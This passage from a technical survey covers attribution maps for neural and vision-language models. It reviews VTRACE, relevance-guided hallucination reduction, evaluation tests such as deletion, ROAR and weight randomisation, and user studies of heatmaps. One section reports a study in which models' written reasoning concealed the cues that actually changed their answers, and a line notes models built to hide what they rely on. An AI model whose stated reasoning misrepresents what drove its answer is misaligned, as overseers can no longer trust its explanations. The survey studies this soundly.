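| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE scored best on every benchmark. It also did better than the other methods on wrong answers and, with few exceptions, on three other models. For example, rollout had a slightly higher insertion area for images on one set of puzzles with InternVL3.5-8B.

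The image-only columns are more convincing because rescaling can't change the order of the patches, but they still depend on how the curves were drawn. In the deletion test, Yuan and colleagues used the lowest output reached so far at each step, so a ranking gets full credit for a drop even if the output recovers at the next step. They also used the average log-probability of the whole response as the target. Much of a response consists of arithmetic or restating the question, so a good score doesn't show that the map explains the final answer equally well.

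VTRACE is also efficient. It explained a whole response in about 0.26 seconds, and at around 3,000 tokens it used 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP needs a separate backward pass for each token it explains.

In four examples, Yuan and colleagues blurred each image patch in turn and checked how much of the measured effect fell within each method's top 20% of patches. VTRACE captured the most of this effect in two images and tied with FlowTracer in a third. It captured less than AttnLRP in the fourth, a snooker scene where VTRACE also marked the player and the edge of the table. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that VTRACE can miss important regions when the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect them.

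### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Relevance can also guide the model while it writes. Allouche and Keshet, in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (May 2026), use AttnLRP to shift relevance from text towards the picture. They call their method LIME, though it has nothing to do with the surrogate method of that name. At each token, the procedure is as follows:

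1. Compute the relevance of every input token for the next word.
2. Change the keys and values in all layers slightly, by gradient descent, so that image tokens get a larger share of the relevance. A KL penalty discourages large changes to the probabilities of the next word.
3. Repeat for up to seven steps, write the word and discard the changes.

The method does not change the model's weights and needs no training data. The table shows some results for POPE's yes/no questions and for free captions.

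| Model | POPE accuracy, before | POPE accuracy, after | Captions with an invented object, before | Captions with an invented object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.8% | 87.9% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.3% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 21.2% |

LLaVA's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image, 72% instead of 75%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. The method also helped models that take audio. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.4% on questions about whether a sound occurs in a recording, with the absent sounds chosen at random.

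The procedure optimises the relevance of the image tokens, so the controls are more informative than the rise in relevance. On questions about objects that were present, LLaVA's accuracy was 83.2% without the method, 90.4% with it and 83.4% when the same procedure favoured random tokens. Favouring only the object's own tokens gave 92.1%, and suppressing them gave 79.8%. This suggests that AttnLRP's scores identify tokens that influence the answer. However, the right answer to all of these questions is "yes", so a general bias towards "yes" would also have raised accuracy. The gains on the full benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects, make that explanation less likely.

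The main limitation is speed. LLaVA wrote 9.4 times more slowly with seven steps and 6.7 times more slowly with five. MemVR, another method that needs no training, reached 86.9% on the same POPE questions and slowed writing by 4%. For most uses, an extra percentage point seems too small a gain to justify the larger slowdown. The settings may also need adjusting for each model and task.

### Whether the written reasoning shows what the model used

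An attribution map for the final answer can mislead when the model's written reasoning is held fixed. Suppose the model writes "I can see red paint" and then answers "red". With that sentence in place, hiding both red patches might lower the probability of "red" only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the patches would score almost zero. If the model had to write its reasoning again without the patches, the probability might fall to 0.1. This larger drop includes the patches' effect through the reasoning, while the smaller one measures only what they add to the reasoning already written.

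VTRACE is designed to recover the second kind of influence from a single run by adding up paths through the written words. Its deletion and insertion tests can't confirm that it succeeds, because they also keep the response fixed. They show that the highlighted patches make the written reasoning more likely, but not whether that reasoning led to the answer.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out some or all of what influenced its answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added misleading cues to questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the cue as a factor.

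Ordinary vision-language models and those trained to imitate written reasoning almost never mentioned the cue. Models trained by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned it much more often. They mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. Some responses reasoned correctly and then switched to the other answer. In one, the model described a refrigerator as more distant than a door but concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

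A map of that whole response would probably highlight the refrigerator and the door, because most of the text is about them, even if something else determined the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose not to check reasoning against attribution scores, since the scores may be unfaithful too. But their cues would be a good way to test the scores. If a thicker box changes the answer, a faithful map for the final answer should highlight the box, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

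## How attribution maps are tested

A planted cue such as the thicker box has a known effect on the answer, but nobody knows the true causes of most predictions, so researchers test maps indirectly. They remove the inputs that a map ranks highest, compare the map with an object or word that should matter, or scramble the model's weights and see whether the map changes.

### Removing inputs in both orders

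The deletion test treats a fast fall in the output as a sign that the map found the important inputs. But the output also falls because the damaged picture looks unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

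Removing the inputs in both orders and measuring the area between the two curves partly corrects for this. Suppose a harsh baseline lowers the output for an image of four patches from 0.9 to 0.1 as soon as any patch is removed. Every map, even a random one, gets an excellent deletion area of 0.2. But both orders produce the same curve, so the area between the curves is zero. Achtibat and colleagues chose this measure for their comparison because they consider it more robust.

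The subtraction cancels only the damage that is the same in both orders. A map with scattered high scores leaves many small holes in the picture, while a compact map leaves one large hole. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that isolating pixels in this way lowers the output more than the loss of information alone would. Changing a few well-chosen pixels can also mislead a network while the object stays visible. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first and then level off, which the paper links to such adversarial examples.

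The baseline also limits what the test can detect. Blurring the red patches of the bus leaves their colour, so a map that correctly highlights the paint looks unfaithful. In the experiment by Jain, Salman and colleagues, random maps did as well as real ones when black squares covered parts of a ResNet's input.

### When a method and its test use the same masks

Perturbation methods have an advantage in these tests because both measure how the model's output changes when parts of the input are removed. On POPE questions to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Gu and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.37 for greedy search and 0.77 for the gradient map LLaVA-CAM. Some of this gap probably reflects better explanations, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

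A perturbation method and a deletion test can make the same mistake because both mask parts of the image. Suppose the model responds to a grey square in the sky as it would to a lorry hiding the bus, so the probability of "bus" falls. The perturbation method then gives that patch of sky a high score. The deletion test greys out the same patch first, the probability falls again, and the map appears faithful. A propagation map that correctly gave the sky a low score would do worse on the test.

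Testing with a different baseline would expose this error, since blurring the sky would not create a lorry. It would not expose errors that every kind of removal causes. Propagation methods can benefit from the same circularity if researchers tune them on deletion tests, as Achtibat and colleagues did with γ.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate lost information from unfamiliar input:

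1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels of every image, for example the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in the map's favour.

One study compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image datasets, with five levels of pixel removal and five networks trained for each setting, 1,350 in total. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores.

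Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy still fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

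The main objection is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose the original model reads the colour of the bus only from patch A, although patch B shows the same paint. A faithful map highlights patch A. But when patch A is removed from every training image, the new network learns to use patch B, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but reply that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs informed the original model, and that when inputs are redundant, accuracy falls sharply once all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more cautiously that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. This seems right, and it makes ROAR a poor test for someone who wants to detect whether a particular model uses a shortcut.

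ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two rankings that use no model. When they removed half of each bird photograph as random single pixels, retrained networks were 71.0% accurate. When they removed a random rectangle covering half the photograph, accuracy was 28.2%. They then applied a Gaussian blur to the maps of several attribution methods and controls. This improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce ROAR's confounds.

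Blurring a map can't add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Song and colleagues prove with a small example that the ROAR score can improve even when a map loses all its information about the model. In the example, an input has two random bits, and the label equals the first. The map ranks the first bit higher for half of the models and the second bit higher for the other half. After the top-ranked bit is removed, the label can therefore still be determined half of the time. If a processing step replaces every map with one that ranks the first bit higher, the label can never be determined after removal. The ROAR score improves, although every model now has the same map.

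*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that ROAR favors smoother maps. Its own method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap. The bias probably also distorts comparisons between maps that score whole patches and maps that score single pixels. It hardly matters for current vision-language models, because few people could afford to retrain one for every method and level of removal, as ROAR requires.

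### Answer spans, outlines and synthetic scenes

Ground-truth tests leave the input intact and compare the map with the part of the input that should matter. For questions about a text, this is often the answer span, the words that state the answer. On the question dataset SQuAD v2, Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring token lies in the span, and how much the span overlaps with the set of all tokens with positive scores (intersection divided by union). These are the results for Mixtral 8x7b.

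| Method | Top token in the span | Overlap with the span |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 96% | 0.72 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 91% | 0.40 |
| AtMan | 86% | 0.83 |
| Last attention map times gradient | 82% | 0.72 |

AttnLRP scores best on the first measure and AtMan on the second. Both measures assume that the model uses only the span, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

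Comparing an attribution map with an object's outline, as AtMan's precision scores do, measures only whether the map looks plausible to people, because a model may recognise a bus by the bus lane. Even when the prediction depends on the bus itself, it may depend only on the windows, and a map that fills the whole outline then scores well despite highlighting patches that had no effect.

Synthetic scenes reduce this problem. CLEVR-XAI, which Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022, pairs computer-generated pictures of simple shapes with questions such as "What colour is the small sphere?" The program that draws each scene records which object the question is about. If it also chooses the colours at random, nothing else in the picture reveals the answer, so a model that is nearly always right must be using that object. The benchmark measures relevance mass accuracy, the share of all positive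 relevance that falls on the object. However, the model may need to use other shapes to identify the small sphere, and the measure counts relevance on those shapes as an error.

Arras and colleagues applied the same measure to their task of finding a verb's subject, and the ranking of methods depended on the measure. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit placed the subject among the top two tokens more often than CP-LRP did, but CP-LRP gave the subject a larger share of its positive relevance (37% against 34%). Another measure counted the subject as correct if its score was positive, and any other token as correct if its score was zero or negative. Random scores reached 50% on this measure and AttnLRP only 33% to 41%, so the assumption that only the subject should have a positive score was evidently wrong.

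The ground truth can contain mistakes too. An earlier study took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those answers and 0.81 with the correct subjects, on a scale where 1 means that the subject always ranks first.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the predictions matched those labels for more than 95% of the training images, then compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

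Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines in a photograph without using a model. A map can therefore look convincing even when it depends on little more than the picture.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass the weight randomisation test depends on whether the signs of their scores are discarded. After several blocks of a network were given random weights, a bird was still recognisable in the maps, and the ranking of the absolute scores remained similar to the original. With the signs included, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the shape of the picture in the map.

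In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code for guided backpropagation that made its maps look even less sensitive than they were. They still confirmed that the maps are insensitive, and found the same failure in several LRP rules. This happens because, if a rule passes back only positive shares, each layer acts as a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches one that gives the same pattern whatever it is applied to.

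Suppose a network has two neurons per layer, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. Relevance that starts on the first output, "bus", becomes 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. Relevance that starts on the second output, "tree", ends as 0.496 and 0.504, so the two maps are almost identical. If the shares are 150% and −50% instead, the total is still conserved, but the scores after three layers are 4.5 and −3.5 for "bus" and −3.5 and 4.5 for "tree". Negative relevance keeps the maps for the two classes distinct, but it also produces large scores that mostly cancel each other.

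Sixt and colleagues tested the rules on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a smaller one. The α-β rules in the table multiply positive shares by α and negative shares by β.

| Rule | Does the map depend on the later layers? |
|---|---|
| positive shares only (α = 1, β = 0), also used in Deep Taylor Decomposition | barely |
| α = 2, β = 1 | barely |
| basic rule in the top layers, α-β rule in the convolutions | partly |
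| basic LRP rule | yes |
| DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input | yes |

The gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The setting of 1,000 for SwinV2-T could therefore share that rule's weakness, while the values of 0.05 and 0.25 that Achtibat and colleagues chose keep most of the negative shares. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading maps from such modified rules as showing the information the model used, not as scores for inputs. The maps may then be useful for some purposes, but not as attribution maps.

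Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped invent LRP, answered in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test itself is biased. In their experiments on three convolutional networks, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better on a test that blurred the regions each method scored highest.

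One problem with the randomisation test is that it gives noisy methods, such as the plain gradient, better scores than clean ones. Maps score well if they differ after randomisation, and two maps of pure random noise differ as much as possible.

The second is that randomising the upper layers preserves some of the network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained correlated because the skip connections carried the original signal around that layer. A faithful map should then stay similar too. Strong features also tend to remain strong. By their formula, if one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another of the same size, random weights make the weaker group contribute more only about 6% of the time. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't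 rank the methods that pass.

This is a convincing case against using the test for rankings. But noise and surviving features in a damaged network can't explain the results of another experiment, in which Sixt and colleagues left the weights alone and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The affected rules produced almost identical maps for the two classes, with a similarity close to 1, while the other methods' maps had similarities between 0.4 and 0.8.

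The test's outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, so it passed this version of the test.

These experiments all used older kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer randomisation on HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own patch-level maps, and the maps changed greatly. We can infer little about LRP from this result. The results on convolutional networks are only a guide to CP-LRP and AttnLRP, but they are fairly reassuring where the epsilon rule applies, because that rule keeps negative relevance. Explaining a second class and comparing the two maps would be a quick way to check.

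### Rankings from different tests

The BERT comparison by You and colleagues includes perturbation and propagation methods on the same model. The combined deletion scores hide how much the results from the two removal orders conflict.

| Method | SST, lowest first (higher is better) | SST, highest first (lower is better) | IMDB, lowest first | IMDB, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.11 | 0.33 | 2.20 | −0.94 |
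| CP-LRP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 3.73 | −3.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3.72 | −2.64 |
| Rollout | 0.72 | 0.38 | 2.85 | 1.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1.98 | 2.70 |

On the short sentences of SST, the top three methods rank in opposite order in the two columns. Leave-one-out is best at finding words that don't matter, and AttnLRP is best at finding words that do. On the longer IMDB reviews, CP-LRP leads in both columns, though by a tiny margin in the first.

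Changing the model can reverse the ranking of two attribution methods, even if the dataset and the kind of test stay the same. On IMDB, rollout beats integrated gradients with BERT but loses to it with LLaMa 2, where Achtibat and colleagues measured an area between the curves of −0.64 for rollout and 1.23 for integrated gradients. One likely reason is that rollout is biased towards early tokens in models that generate text.

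AtMan's results vary just as widely. It did worse than random scores on IMDB with LLaMa 2, yet had the best overlap with answer spans with Mixtral. Since the models differ, the choice of test can't explain the whole difference. But a method that suppresses one token at a time can easily find a few words that state the answer, whereas the evidence in a film review is spread over many words.

Neither masking nor propagation methods win in every test. In deletion tests, AttnLRP beat Kernel SHAP on a vision transformer and the perturbation method ReAGent on Qwen3-VL-8B. Greedy search beat gradient maps by a wide margin on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5, but Gu and colleagues did not compare it with LRP. It is therefore still unclear whether greedy search or AttnLRP gives the more faithful map of a vision-language model.

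## What a person can and cannot infer from a map

Even when a method computes a map's scores correctly, readers can take a score for something it doesn't measure. A common mistake is to assume that strengthening an input with a positive score will raise the output, and that changing an input with a score near zero will make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical study that interpreted Shapley values this way, concluding that eligibility criteria with values close to zero had no effect on its measure of patients' survival.

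### Why a score is not a forecast

The function f(x) = x² − x has output 0 and slope 1 at x = 1, so raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. If a method's scores must add up to the difference between the output at x = 1 and the output at a baseline, x gets the whole difference because it is the only input, and its score depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x |
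|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The score can be negative, zero or positive across the three rows, even though the model and the input are the same and a small increase in x always raises the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. This is the Shapley value's efficiency axiom.
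- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black picture usually meets the second condition.
- The model belongs to a rich class. For any behaviour near the current input, the class contains models that behave this way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour.

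Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases, and decides by some rule that uses only the scores. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule recognises each of the two behaviours, measured on the models where it does worst. Under the four premises,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. They leave the function unchanged near the input and alter it elsewhere until the difference from the baseline gives the required score. A model whose output rises near the input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls there.

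The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, but not leave-one-out or LIME, whose scores need not add up to the total change. It doesn't strictly apply to LRP either, because LRP has no explicit baseline, but LRP's scores may still not predict the effect of a change.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables of data and three sets of small images, with ten networks for each. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores showed the direction of the effect, or whether there was a sizeable effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables.

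On images, every method performed close to chance. However, the inputs were single pixels, which rarely have much effect on their own, so this result is weak evidence about maps that score whole patches.

### Questions that do have an answer

The theorem does not cover some questions about how changing an input affects the output. In a linear model, dividing an input's score by its distance from the baseline gives its coefficient. In any smooth model, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input.

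For larger changes, the reliable method is to make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether an input matters. With n randomly chosen values of one input, the chance of detecting an effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect of interest, δ is the range of the input and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With an effect of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and a slope of at most 1, five runs give a 92% chance. But the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, need roughly 20,000 runs.

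A precise question takes much less computation to answer. For example, a user can test whether the bus lane affects the answer "bus" by painting over the lane and asking the model again. The result still depends on what replaces the lane, but the user knows which change they tested.

### Three maps of the same bus

Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In the bus example, the three main perturbation methods give these scores.

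| Method | Patch A | Patch B | Word "colour" | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | How much does the output fall if only this input is removed? |
| LIME, all masked copies weighted equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | How much does this input add on average if each other input is present half the time? |
| Shapley value | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 | How much does this input add on average over all orders of adding the inputs? |

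All three methods use the same eight outputs and differ only in the weights they assign. Patch A raises the output only when the word is present and patch B is absent. Leave-one-out gives this case no weight, LIME gives it a quarter and the Shapley value gives it a sixth.

Leave-one-out is the right method for testing whether the model needs one particular patch. None of the three rows shows whether the model needs the picture at all, because testing that requires removing both patches.

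Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and the definition of a missing input. The target output is another such choice. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the questions "Why husky?", "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". A wet nose that supports both breeds equally would be bright in a map for the first question and dark in a map for the second.

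### How often methods disagree and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

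Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For a recurrent network that sorted news articles by topic, they looked at the 11 highest-scoring words in each sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both maps.

On photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the parts being ranked. LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top superpixels, while the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is weak evidence that either is right, since both fit a linear model to masked copies of the photograph made from the same superpixels.

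In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a network that predicted a criminal risk score. When they noticed a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned which explanation better matched the participant's intuition, a criterion that favours plausible maps whether or not they are faithful.

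Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Always using the same method is also risky. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on eight image models and found that their rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanations from different methods agree more. This reduces the conflict users face, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the maps are faithful.

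### Where, but not what

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but not which features the model used there. If the heatmap highlights the red side of the bus, the model may have used its colour, shine, straight edge or lettering. These would all produce the same map because they are in the same place. Changing the bus to blue in the image and running the model again would test whether the colour mattered.

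Other kinds of evidence have no specific location. The sepia tone that LIME could not capture is spread over the whole picture, and a count is a property of a group of objects. If a model answers "three" when asked how many buses there are, a map can highlight all three buses, but it would look the same if the model had counted the wheels and divided by the number on each bus.

A map is even harder to interpret when the model's answer depends on something being absent. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether there is a dog in a street scene. Covering any single patch would probably leave that probability at about 0.95, so every leave-one-out score would be close to zero. Software that rescales each map to the full range of colours may then turn tiny random differences into bright spots, even though the dog's absence isn't located in any one patch.

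*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) shows maps for several bird classes that all highlight the bird's head. Its method extends LRP by passing relevance only through chosen units in the network, which gives a separate map for each unit or group of units. These maps can distinguish a feather pattern from a beak shape in the same spot, but a person still has to work out what each unit responds to.

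### Do maps help people predict the model?

A map that helps a person understand a model should also help them predict what the model will do with new pictures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants and three image classifiers. Participants saw five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice. Some also saw attribution maps for the first five pictures in each round, but not for the new ones. A control group saw maps of what stands out in a picture, computed without the model.

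One task used a classifier that, like the one in the original LIME study, told huskies from wolves by the background. Another used two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape, and the third used two species of fox that the model often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| Shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
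|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers only | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion (covering one region at a time) | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Maps helped greatly with the biased classifier, where Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy by 21 percentage points. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original husky study because it had control groups and measured what people could predict rather than whether they trusted the model. Over all three rounds, some maps also helped significantly with the leaves, but none did with the foxes.

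Colin and colleagues think the foxes are difficult because the maps show where to look but not what to look for. Learning that a model uses the ears doesn't help if both species' ears look similar. They tested this by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. For the foxes, the regions were highly similar with every method. With only three tasks, the pattern could have other causes, but the explanation fits well with the fact that a heatmap marks only location.

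Some of the methods that scored best on the deletion test were among the least useful for the huskies and leaves, so a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that a map will help anyone. The test may still measure faithfulness, since a faithful map can be too complicated to learn from.

### Finding a cue nobody has mentioned

The snow behind the wolves is easy to see and name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps also reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They checked that adding the cue to images of other classes made the models assign more than 85% of them to that class, compared with less than 10% for normal models.

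The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it for normal models that ignored it. The table shows each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dog breeds, model relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
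| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog breeds, the two kinds of model were nearly indistinguishable, so a tag that is bright on the map is weak evidence that the model uses it. The results for blur were worse, because no method reliably revealed that a model depended on it.

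A user who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at pictures without it. For every method except guided backpropagation, the two models' maps differed on such X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But someone with a single model has nothing to compare its maps with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of how well some explanations can reveal unknown cues, but it also compares models that have learned a cue with models that haven't.

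Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Half of the conditions warned participants of possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which scores concepts named in advance, and a method that shows influential training images. These are the median ratings.

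| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective because participants did not reject the faulty model. That seems slightly harsh, since with SmoothGrad the faulty model's rating fell from 4 to 3 while the normal model's did not fall, so the maps gave people some reason for doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave a lower rating.

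The developers of these models weren't trying to hide anything from the participants. But Krishna and colleagues note that researchers have also built models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

### The wider record of user studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images, published up to early 2024. Of these, 47 compared people with and without maps. Maps improved performance in 26 studies, made no difference in 33 and worsened it in 14. These numbers add up to more than 47 because some studies found different effects in different conditions. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

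How much maps help people depends mostly on the task. Maps were most consistently useful for finding biases and bugs, and AI developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and check hypotheses about their models. Maps also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart when shown as feedback during their training. But they rarely helped people classify pictures themselves, and in some studies they made people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

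In five of the reviewed studies, people judged models that answer questions about images. One study found benefits throughout, one found none, and three found that the effect depended on conditions such as whether the model was right.

More recent work on vision-language models doesn't always measure performance. In *Saliency-R1* (2026), 12 volunteers rated maps for ten questions, giving the base model's maps an average of 3.6 out of 5 and the new model's maps 4.5. These ratings measured plausibility, meaning whether the maps were coherent and relevant to the question and answer. The study did not ask the volunteers to predict what the model would do.

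### Maps as advice to doctors

In the medical studies Müller reviewed, maps usually did not improve experts' diagnoses. In one of these studies, the maps led doctors to see disease in normal images.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested maps and written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. A vision-language model suggested a finding for each X-ray, such as "pneumonia", and was right in 70% of cases. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both.

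Written explanations made participants rely too much on the model. Adding a map reduced this effect, and text with a map was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. This may be because readers can check the text against the map, though the experiment didn't test that.

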